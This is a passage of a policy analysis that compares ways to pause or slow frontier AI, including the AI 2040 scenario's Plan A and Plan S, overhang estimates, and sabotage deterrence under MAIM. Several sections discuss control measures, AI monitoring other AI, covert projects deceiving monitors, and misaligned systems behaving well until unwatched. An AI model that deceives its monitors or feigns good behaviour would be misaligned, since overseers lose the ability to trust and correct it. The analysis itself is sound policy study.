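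A moratorium alone would slow development without stopping it, since laboratories would keep training on the chips they have. Laboratories would also have to choose between using those chips for training and using them to serve customers, and commercial pressure to end the moratorium would grow with demand for AI services. The hardwired pause partly addresses that pressure, because it keeps the supply of ordinary AI services growing.

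The European Union might be able to start a moratorium without the United States or China. An opinion piece reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders* urges the EU to ban exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. A ban would have little effect at first, because the more than 200 EUV machines that ASML had shipped by 2024 would keep printing chips. But those machines need regular maintenance, and VietNamNet's *TSMC và ASML có thể vô hiệu hoá thiết bị đúc chip* reports that, according to anonymous sources, ASML can disable them remotely. If Europe had the machines disabled, it would stop production of most of the world's advanced chips, including those for phones, and could expect severe retaliation.

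Dismantling the supply chain would mean scrapping the machines and breaking up the companies that know how to build them. This would be the most durable of these measures, because a government that changed its mind would have to recreate ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers. But if researchers solved the safety problem after five years, people might wait another decade for the benefits. Dismantling the supply chain would also be the most dangerous measure for some countries to take alone. If the United States and its allies scrapped their EUV machines while China kept its 340 DUV machines, China would become the leading producer of AI chips.

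## Slow scaling under an agreement, or an indefinite shutdown

The draft treaty and the hardwired pause would both stop frontier development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the compute-share rules and the risk cap, proposed continuing it slowly instead. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. It prefers slow progress to an open-ended halt mainly because it expects a halt to break down.

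### Five plans

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the next president has five options:

| Plan | What the United States does | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| A: slow scaling | Agrees with China to raise capabilities gradually, each checking on the other | Both want the deal, can detect breaches and judge correctly what is safe |
| B: sabotage | Spends some of its lead on safety and disrupts Chinese AI projects | Sabotage buys enough time without starting a war |
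| C: burn the lead | Spends some of its lead on safety, but stays ahead of China | A few extra months are enough |
| D: default | Lets companies race to automate AI research | Systems built at full speed turn out to be controllable |
| S: shut it all down | Agrees with other countries to ban AI research | The ban lasts until somebody knows how to proceed safely |

Plan S is a halt on AI development. According to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI research under the plan becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

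Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, estimated the risks in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues, which is roughly Plan D. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. He doubts that a few extra months, which is all Plan C can offer, would be enough to solve alignment.

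The team wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D in which negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The team doesn't expect Plan A to be adopted. 80,000 Hours reports that the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports estimates of 3 to 15 percent from individual members.

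### How Plan A works

The plan has five stages:

1. Both governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They move the chips into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect, and stop training in the meantime.
2. In the early 2030s, companies resume training in those data centres, below a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.
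3. Companies publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private and the weights of frontier models stay secret.
4. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and uses them to work on alignment.
5. Once governments are convinced that AI systems are aligned, they hand them some powers, such as a veto over launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

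In *Introducing Plan A*, the team expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Expert-level AI systems would work in sealed data centres, with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor the expert-level systems. Mitchell Porter, commenting on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks people would lose control anyway if millions of such minds were at work.

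Most capability gains would come from more compute rather than better algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that a larger model of a familiar design is only slightly more dangerous, whereas safety methods that worked on the old design may fail on a new one. Extra compute also lets companies use safer methods that are less efficient. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text even if a model that reasoned in unreadable numbers needed only a tenth of the compute.

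Governments can also destroy data centres, whereas they can't erase knowledge of an algorithm. Plan A would therefore put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could seize or destroy them more easily. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival to keep running. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the compute that the other had added since the deal began. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

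*Plan A by AI 2040* expects the slowdown to feel extremely fast. In its scenario, the American economy grows by around 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The government pays everyone else a dividend. The paper suggests that growth of 30 to 60 percent a year is more likely. Even that would give voters a reason to support the agreement, and they would not have that reason under a halt.

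### How large an overhang would be

The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. The race might then be more dangerous than today's because of an overhang. If the stock of chips grows by a factor *h* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, then after *t* years of halt developers can jump ahead by

(*h* × *a*)^*t*.

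The table shows the jump in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips, for some illustrative rates. The last column shows how long developers would take, at roughly today's pace, to match the gain in the five-year column. This assumes that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, a figure 80,000 Hours takes from Epoch AI, and that algorithms improve threefold each year.

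| During the halt | *h* | *a* | Jump after 5 years | Jump after 10 years | Time to gain the 5-year jump at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue to improve | 1.35 | 1.5 | 34 times | 1,160 times | 18 months |
| Chip stock grows, research slows | 1.35 | 1.2 | 11 times | 124 times | 13 months |
| Chip output stops, research continues | 1 | 1.5 | 7.6 times | 58 times | 11 months |
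| Chip output stops, research slows | 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 5 months |
| A tenth of the chips fail each year, research slows | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 2 months |

The third and fourth rows assume that new chips only replace those that fail. Even in the first row, where the overhang lets developers make up about 18 months of lost progress, a five-year halt still delays them by around three and a half years. The danger is that they make those 18 months of progress suddenly, leaving no time to study the systems in between. If governments also stop chip production and slow research, the jump shrinks to five months of progress.

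### Plan A's own overhang

The world would build up far more compute under Plan A than under a halt. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, uses the Plan A team's figures to estimate that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement) about five times faster.

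An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. By comparison, a five-year halt during which the chip stock grew by 35 percent a year would shorten it to about four months. The overhang is therefore a better argument against Plan A than against Plan S, unless governments actually destroy the new compute when the deal ends.

Davidson doubts that governments would destroy a rival's data centres if it broke the agreement. They would have to detect the breach and act within days or even hours, while the cheat might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for ways to deceive the monitors. They would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, and the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a breach, since it would lose its own data centres in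 return.

The distribution of compute makes this worse. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. If both sides destroyed everything built since the deal, only old chips in storage would be left, and the United States would own 80 percent of those and China 8 percent. So if the United States cheated and China carried out its threat, China would end up further behind. Both sides would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and with them most of their economies, to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding.

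Kokotajlo replies that frightened governments would accept the cost, and that if they weren't frightened enough, the danger would probably be moderate and the world would still have gained several years to prepare. But this assumes that governments are frightened when they ought to be, and he says his biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for a human decision. That would prevent hesitation, but one false alarm could destroy most of the economy.

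Davidson would rather freeze the construction of chips and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable and says he would be happy with a version of Plan A that did this, though he worries that nobody can undo progress in algorithms. Davidson's best argument is that governments can easily start with few chips and add more later, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had come to depend on. The same reasoning supports starting with Plan S and moving to slow scaling later.

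*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a faster explosion is necessarily much more dangerous. The risk also depends on how well people understand alignment when it begins, and Plan A should improve that understanding every year. This argument supports Plan A if the deal collapses late, after alignment research has made real progress. It is weaker if the deal collapses in 2033, because the world would already have 100 times the compute but not yet the expert-level AI researchers.

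### What happened after other pauses

Pauses in other technologies had very different results. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume, and when it did in September 1961, it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb in history. The United States had prepared less and did not begin a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

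The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship construction, and its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. However, battleships take years to build, and Britain's armour industry had shrunk so much during the pause that the navy had to order armour from Czechoslovakia. A pause that shrinks the industry can therefore slow the race that follows.

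In 1974, biologists stopped certain gene-splicing experiments. They resumed them within about two years under safety rules they had worked out in the meantime, and no dangerous rush followed.

These cases suggest that an overhang isn't inevitable, but that a side that prepares for the end of a pause can gain a lot. None of them involved a technology that could improve itself.

### Which agreement would last longer

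The lengths of past agreements are not much help either, because they vary so widely. The test moratorium lasted less than three years and the naval limits lasted 14. The START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear arsenals for about three decades, until the last one expired in 2026. A decade is a reasonable guess for Plan S, but these examples don't justify much confidence in it.

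Plan A is also an agreement between rivals, and Friedman reports that the team gives it a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6 percent a year at a constant rate. The risk that a deal breaks down is therefore a reason to prefer Plan A only if Plan S is substantially less stable or its collapse would be more dangerous.

There are good reasons to think Plan S would be less stable than Plan A. It offers people fewer benefits, and commercial pressure to end it would grow every year. But Plan S's ban is also simpler than Plan A's changing limit, because any large training run would breach it. Plan A requires governments to agree again and again on what is safe, while more countries and companies acquire the means to start an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo says nobody really knows what will be politically possible in a few years, and that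 he might switch to Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable.

It is also unclear how his 15 percent estimate fits with the 48 percent. If every serious impairment counts as a collapse and the 15 percent includes those cases, the chance of catastrophe after a collapse can't be more than about 31 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.48), even if Plan A is perfectly safe whenever it holds. That is much lower than the risk he sees in today's race, so most of the plan's benefits would have to survive its collapse. If the 15 percent instead applies only when the deal holds, and a collapse brings back a risk of at least 50 percent, the total risk is at least 32 percent.

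### What a covert project gains

Supporters of Plan S can answer the overhang argument by proposing to remove chip capacity as well. A halt could include retiring training chips, or even dismantling the factories and machines that make them. The overhang would then be close to that in the last row of the table, and whoever restarted the race would first have to rebuild the chip industry.

Another proposal, from the online discussion of the scenario, would allow research but restrict the supply of chips heavily enough to slow progress. Its supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. For a 1,000-fold gap to take that long to close, algorithms could improve by a factor of only 1.26 to 1.6 a year, so the chip shortage would have to slow research a great deal.

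Kokotajlo answers that a covert project gains more when everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, the legal projects can move fast enough to stay ahead of it, but they shouldn't go much faster than that because the covert project will probably steal some of their progress. Under Plan S, the legal projects hardly advance, so a covert project that nobody finds will eventually overtake them.

The team's figures give a rough idea of how long that would take. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, an apparent team member says a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The team expects a tenfold cut in compute to slow self-improvement sixfold. If that relationship extends to larger cuts, the covert project would need about 14 years to do what a leading laboratory could have done in one. The team's range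 for its estimate gives between 6 and 22 years.

A Plan S that lasted five years would therefore probably end before the covert project succeeded, while one that lasted 20 years might not. Removing chip capacity would also help. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year and the project couldn't replace them, less than a quarter would be left after 14 years.

The same commenter estimates that, under Plan A, a covert project has about a 10 percent chance of reaching expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and the deal has about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or degrading by then. If those estimates are right, a plan should give up some protection against covert projects when doing so makes the agreement much more likely to last. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that the estimates depend heavily on guesses about how much compute a covert project would need.

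Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the covert project succeeds. Under Plan A, the project would face a world with millions of expert-level AI systems that could help defend against it, whereas under Plan S it might have the only advanced system in existence.

Enforcing Plan S would also be intrusive. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that slowing research tenfold would require massive AI-assisted surveillance, because the line between legal and forbidden research is much less clear than it is for human cloning. More capable AI would make the surveillance easier, but governments that waited for it might start the halt too late.

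### Whether each side would want the deal

Friedman accepts that the United States and China both have reason to fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that a common danger doesn't settle what each would get from an agreement. China would gain access to American methods, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to China like a way to hold it back.

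*Introducing Plan A* expects China to agree because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The leading country needs a different reason. MIRI argues that a winner who loses control of its AI has won nothing, and Kokotajlo adds that whoever did control it might become a dictator. This won't persuade American leaders who expect to control superintelligence themselves.

The Communist Party might also understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI under foreign inspection. Friedman adds that Plan A needs the American government to direct private companies and the Chinese government to be transparent, and neither is good at what the plan requires of it. He would start with smaller measures, such as notifications, limited inspections of civilian data centres and shared tests for specific dangerous capabilities.

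Mowshowitz, who wrote *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible before they were signed. In early 2020, few people expected governments to close most businesses within months. Kokotajlo himself has moved some way towards Friedman's position, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

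Friedman notes that even with verification, both countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring devices and the people who settle disputes. Inspections also can't keep a country's next government in the deal, as the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement showed. Plan A would need to account for about 99 percent of AI compute within roughly three years, and its team says much of the necessary work hasn't started or is behind schedule. Even if inspectors reported every training run accurately, they might not be able to tell whether the resulting systems were safe.

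### Publishing the research

Plan A would require companies to publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques. The team thinks this would speed up safety research and let outsiders discover whether a company or a government had trained its models to serve its own political interests. Rival companies would have a reason to expose dangerous work. Companies would also have less to gain from racing to find new algorithms, because they couldn't keep them secret.

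Researchers may still compete for reputation, or for the few months' advantage of being first, even if they have to publish everything. Google published the transformer in 2017 without being forced to, and other companies built an industry on it.

Publication would also help covert projects. Someone with hidden chips could apply each new method to an open-weight model. A project that could copy half of the advances it needed would have to make only the other half itself, which might cut the 14 years estimated above to seven. Many improvements work well only at a scale that a covert project can't reach, which gives some protection.

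Methods that regulators judged too dangerous to use would also be public. Davidson points out that a country leaving the deal could adopt all of them at once, which adds to the overhang. Governments can't reverse the publication that Plan A calls for, because people would still know the methods even if the data centres were destroyed. Governments could keep the benefits for enforcement by showing the dangerous methods only to inspectors and selected safety researchers, but the public would have to trust those people to report abuses.

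China would keep the published methods if the deal collapsed. Davidson thinks this could let China win a later race and leave the world with a single dictator, though he considers the lower risk of an AI takeover more important. The same openness is part of the deal's appeal to smaller countries, because it makes a monopoly less likely.

### What the extra time is for

A halt or a slowdown only postpones the danger unless people use the time to solve the problem. Under Plan A, they would first build systems for controlling AI that might be misaligned, then train expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, at least in most situations. They would then use huge numbers of these AIs to look for a kind of AI whose safety people can understand, or even prove.

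Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough to solve alignment, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could plausibly solve it in a few years. Whether to rely on AI for this research is a central disagreement between the two plans. If expert-level AI is safe enough to use and speeds up alignment research that much, Plan S gives up the most useful tool available. But if such systems can deceive the people checking their work, Plan A relies on their help when that is most dangerous.

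Deciding when to resume is difficult under either plan because a misaligned system that understands its situation might behave well until it no longer has to. Years of good behaviour therefore don't prove that a system is safe. Plan A allows the pause at expert level to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, and the scenario's date of 2040 is only a guess. *Introducing Plan A* says that if trustworthy AI systems asked for time until 2100 before building superintelligence, people should let them have it.

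Each country would regulate its own companies, and no global regulator would decide when development may resume. Countries would watch one another and could threaten to destroy each other's compute. Whether one country could resume development alone would therefore depend on how credible that threat is.

Suppose two governments each have a 10 percent chance of approving an unsafe system and a 30 percent chance of rejecting a safe one, and make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, an unsafe system gets through 1 percent of the time, but they block a safe one 51 percent of the time. If either may go ahead alone, an unsafe system gets through 19 percent of the time, and they block a safe one 9 percent of the time. The draft treaty's council would require joint approval. Plan A requires it only while governments believe the threat, and moves towards letting each decide alone if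 they stop believing it. Joint approval protects people less if both governments rely on the same flawed research.

Each increase in capability also brings another chance of error. If regulators approve ten increases and each has a 1.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 15 percent. Under Plan S, nobody has to make these decisions while the halt lasts, but someone must still decide when to end it. In the version that Kokotajlo's team considers best, countries stop, spend several years agreeing on a safe way forward, and then resume. If they set the conditions for resuming before the halt began, they would know less about the technology, but nobody could yet tell which country or company those conditions would favour.

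## Preventing development by threat of sabotage

Plan A's threat to destroy a rival's compute backs up an agreement signed by both sides. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) uses a similar threat but doesn't need an agreement first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

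*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If the country lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. A great power would therefore disable a rival's project before it succeeded, and a government that expects this has much less reason to start one. The clearest provocation would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own.

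Escalation would start with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments will drift into this standoff whether or not anyone recommends it. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that can tell a dangerous project from ordinary services for customers. They also want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

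For a threat of sabotage to work, rivals must detect the project, agree on what counts as going too far, disable the project in time, disable it again if its owners rebuild it, and avoid starting a war.

### How likely it is

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects that it would lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent likely).
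- If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the first two claims are enough for that delay, and there is a 42 percent chance that both are true. The 17-point difference covers the cases most likely to end in war, in which China's sabotage works and the United States refuses to back down.

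### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A research project that may lead to dominance |
| When the other side responds | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
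| Warning signs | Incoming missiles | Scattered evidence over months or years |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and perhaps more |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that remain open to attack |

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

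Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether a country can strike back or even knows who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

They are right that some common objections miss the point, but the Iranian comparison is not reassuring. Barnett and Scher list other cases of sabotage, against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany and North Korea, though North Korea still built a bomb. None of these targets could have retaliated with a large nuclear strike, as both the United States and China could.

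### Seeing the project

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spies would also have to follow more than a dozen laboratories, and a government that caught them might assume they had come to steal the technology.

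It could be disastrous to miss a rival's dash to superintelligence or to raise a false alarm. For example, China might buy a large number of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a dash. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making a dash in a given year, and that analysts raise the alarm in 90 percent of years with a dash and 10 percent of years without one. Only about one alarm in three would be correct.

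Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true if governments would attack on poor intelligence anyway, but if they would do so only because MAIM calls for it, the doctrine makes each false alarm more dangerous.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a country the leverage to demand them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that this is circular. A country can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't see, and it can't see the breach until it has used the threat to win the right to inspect. It could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be a much more aggressive form of blackmail.

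### Deciding what counts as too far

Unlike a missile launch, the automation of AI research happens gradually. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code, but people still choose the research goals. If the next model also chooses some of the goals, and the one after that chooses most of them, it's hard to say which step justifies an attack. A country could keep taking steps that are each too small to provoke one.

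Setting the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, doesn't solve this. MIRI notes that training a model to be good at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after training.

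Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly observes that Russia is more careful because it can't be sure what would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

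In those examples, a country can stay well clear of the line by leaving power grids and foreign airspace alone. That is much harder for an AI company when the vague line is around AI research, which it does every day. Ambiguity might discourage the company from attempting a sudden large advance, but it gives the company little guidance about whether the next small advance would cross the line.

MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But they would be using threats to prevent advanced AI altogether, so people would lose many more of its benefits than Hendrycks and colleagues want to give up.

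### Acting in time

Here is an illustrative timeline for a government that notices a possible recursion and escalates gradually:

| Days after the first warning | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | Analysts confirm the warning |
| 45 | Leaders agree to act |
| 60 | Covert sabotage takes effect |
| 90 | The government learns whether the sabotage worked |
| 100 | It can launch an open attack |

If the recursion takes a year to produce a decisive capability, the government can do all of this and have almost nine months left to negotiate or try again. If it takes 80 days, the government gets one covert attempt and doesn't find out in time whether it succeeded. If it takes 40 days, the government will know about the danger by then but won't have agreed to act. If it takes two weeks, analysts will still be checking the first report.

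A government that expects only 40 days can skip the confirmation or go straight to an open attack, but it would then lose the gradual escalation that is supposed to keep MAIM stable. It could also attack on weaker evidence, before it sees a recursion.

Estimates of how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, while critics think days or weeks are possible. Mazarr expects a long series of uneven advances, with scientific discoveries and new weapons taking years to test and manufacture. On this view, there may never be a single moment when one country can dominate the other.

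MAIM suits only the middle of this range. Delaney notes that very fast progress would catch a rival by surprise, while slow progress might never give the leader a decisive advantage. A rival has both a reason to attack and enough time to do it only if progress falls between these speeds.

### Doing it again

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after sabotage they can resume from the last undamaged copy. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the ones it could have affected. Data centres are harder to replace than a training run, but a country can rebuild them or move the work elsewhere.

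Suppose an attacker strikes a project every six months, and each successful attack sets it back by two months. If every attack succeeds, the project advances at two thirds of its normal speed, and three years of work take four and a half. If half the attacks succeed, the work takes about 3.6 years. To stop the project completely, the attacker would have to destroy progress as fast as the developers made it.

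In the war games that MIRI describes, the players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects, but even physical attacks never stopped either one. However, the number of games was small.

Slowing the race could still be valuable, but a threat that only delays a project may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. This is slightly overstated, because a country that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and can use them for other things.

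How much that matters depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose a government values winning at 100. If sabotage fails 10 percent of the time, a successful attack must harm the government by more than about 11, on top of the lost prize, to deter it from racing. If sabotage fails half the time, the harm must exceed 100. Losing some data centres might be enough in the first case, but probably not in the second, when the prize is supposed to be dominance over every rival.

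Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race, because the country would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think sabotage could be more effective than critics believe, since frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years.

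*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Delaney therefore lists deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as a policy for supporters of MAIM. But a national slowdown needs secure model weights, so a government would struggle to pursue both strategies at once.

### Avoiding a war

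A country can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

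Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues also fear that two countries watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each might attack early because it expected the other to do the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard the attempt to dominate everyone else as the real act of aggression, and the threat to sabotage it as self-defence. They also think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it had no more limited way to slow its rivals. This is a good argument for having limited options, but it doesn't show that the target would treat a limited attack as limited.

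Delaney's estimates help show what the gamble depends on. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 40 percent, and falls to 20 percent in the 25 percent of cases in which the United States backs down. The strategy then lowers the total risk only if fewer than half of the 17 percent of cases in which it refuses lead to a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. If backing down reduces the AI risk only to 35 percent, the limit falls to about one in eight refusals. A six-month delay might well reduce the risk by no more than that.

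### AI that gives nobody dominance

A threat to sabotage bids for dominance may not deter ordinary commercial development. A defender of the proposal, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, explains that a government worries about the gap between its own AI and its rival's. If American and Chinese companies advance at the same pace, neither government has much reason to attack, even if both countries are about to lose control of their systems. The threat may also fail to deter a developer from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, since doing so doesn't give the developer dominance.

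Hendrycks and Khoja count loss of control as a separate reason for sabotage, and say that a recursion would alarm even allies. That could extend the threat to commercial projects, but only if governments took the danger very seriously. A government frightened enough to attack foreign laboratories for this reason should also want to restrain its own, and could offer to do so as part of a deal.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend to spare ordinary AI services, but this would also be hard because a company can use the same model and chips to serve customers and do research. Governments may also be reluctant to interfere with their own companies. MIRI suggests they could let companies race ahead for fear of spoiling their country's chance of winning.

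### Whether threats lead to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. Countries have little reason to accept inspectors today, but they might prefer inspections to constant fear of attack. An agreement would also need enforcement, which the ability to disable a rival's project would provide.

Threats of sabotage could also make an agreement harder to verify, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its data centres, spread them out and protect them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and making their societies more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say that their strategy is not meant to restrict the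 pace of AI progress. These proposals may make war less likely, but they leave companies free to build systems that nobody can control.

The dispute over *AI 2040* shows how easily the threat of sabotage can become part of an agreement. In the online discussion of the scenario, Hendrycks complained that it included a threat of mutual compute destruction closely related to MAIM without citing MAIM, although he had raised this with the team before publication. He added that his own proposal also discussed verification between countries at length.

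The two ideas overlap, but Plan A's agreed limits, inspectors and exposed data centres give the threat of sabotage much of what it lacks in the simplest form of MAIM. Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. A government that wanted to keep this option would have to add an exception to Mazarr's promise for breaches of the agreement.

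## Going ahead without a stop

Many people who worry about advanced AI still think it would be a mistake to stop developing it. Some want the United States, or a group of democracies, to stay ahead and use the lead to make AI safe. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary regulation, or would rather prepare society to withstand the damage. None of these strategies needs rivals to stop together, which is the hardest part of a pause, but each depends on assumptions of its own:

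| Strategy | Technology | Actors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead | Developers can learn to make AI safe within months or a few years | The leader is careful and spends its lead on safety | Rivals can't buy enough chips or steal the models |
| Regulate as usual | AI changes society over decades, without a sudden jump | Companies and officials keep people in charge of important decisions | Rules on the use of AI work even when capable models are widely available |
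| Build resilience | Defence keeps up with attack | Somebody pays for protection that benefits everyone | People install the defences in time |

### Staying ahead

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely. Lawfare quotes the company calling its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

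His first reason is a strong argument against a pause that leaves China out, but a much weaker one against a pause that binds both countries, unless China could cheat. In June, Anthropic itself had suggested a global mechanism that could pause development, as Scientific American reported.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, democratic countries would coordinate their companies' pace, seek an understanding with China and keep restricting its access to chips.

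The Trump administration has put much more weight on winning than on slowing down. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump sees AI as a contest with China and favours minimal regulation, and that he and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Two days after Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT".

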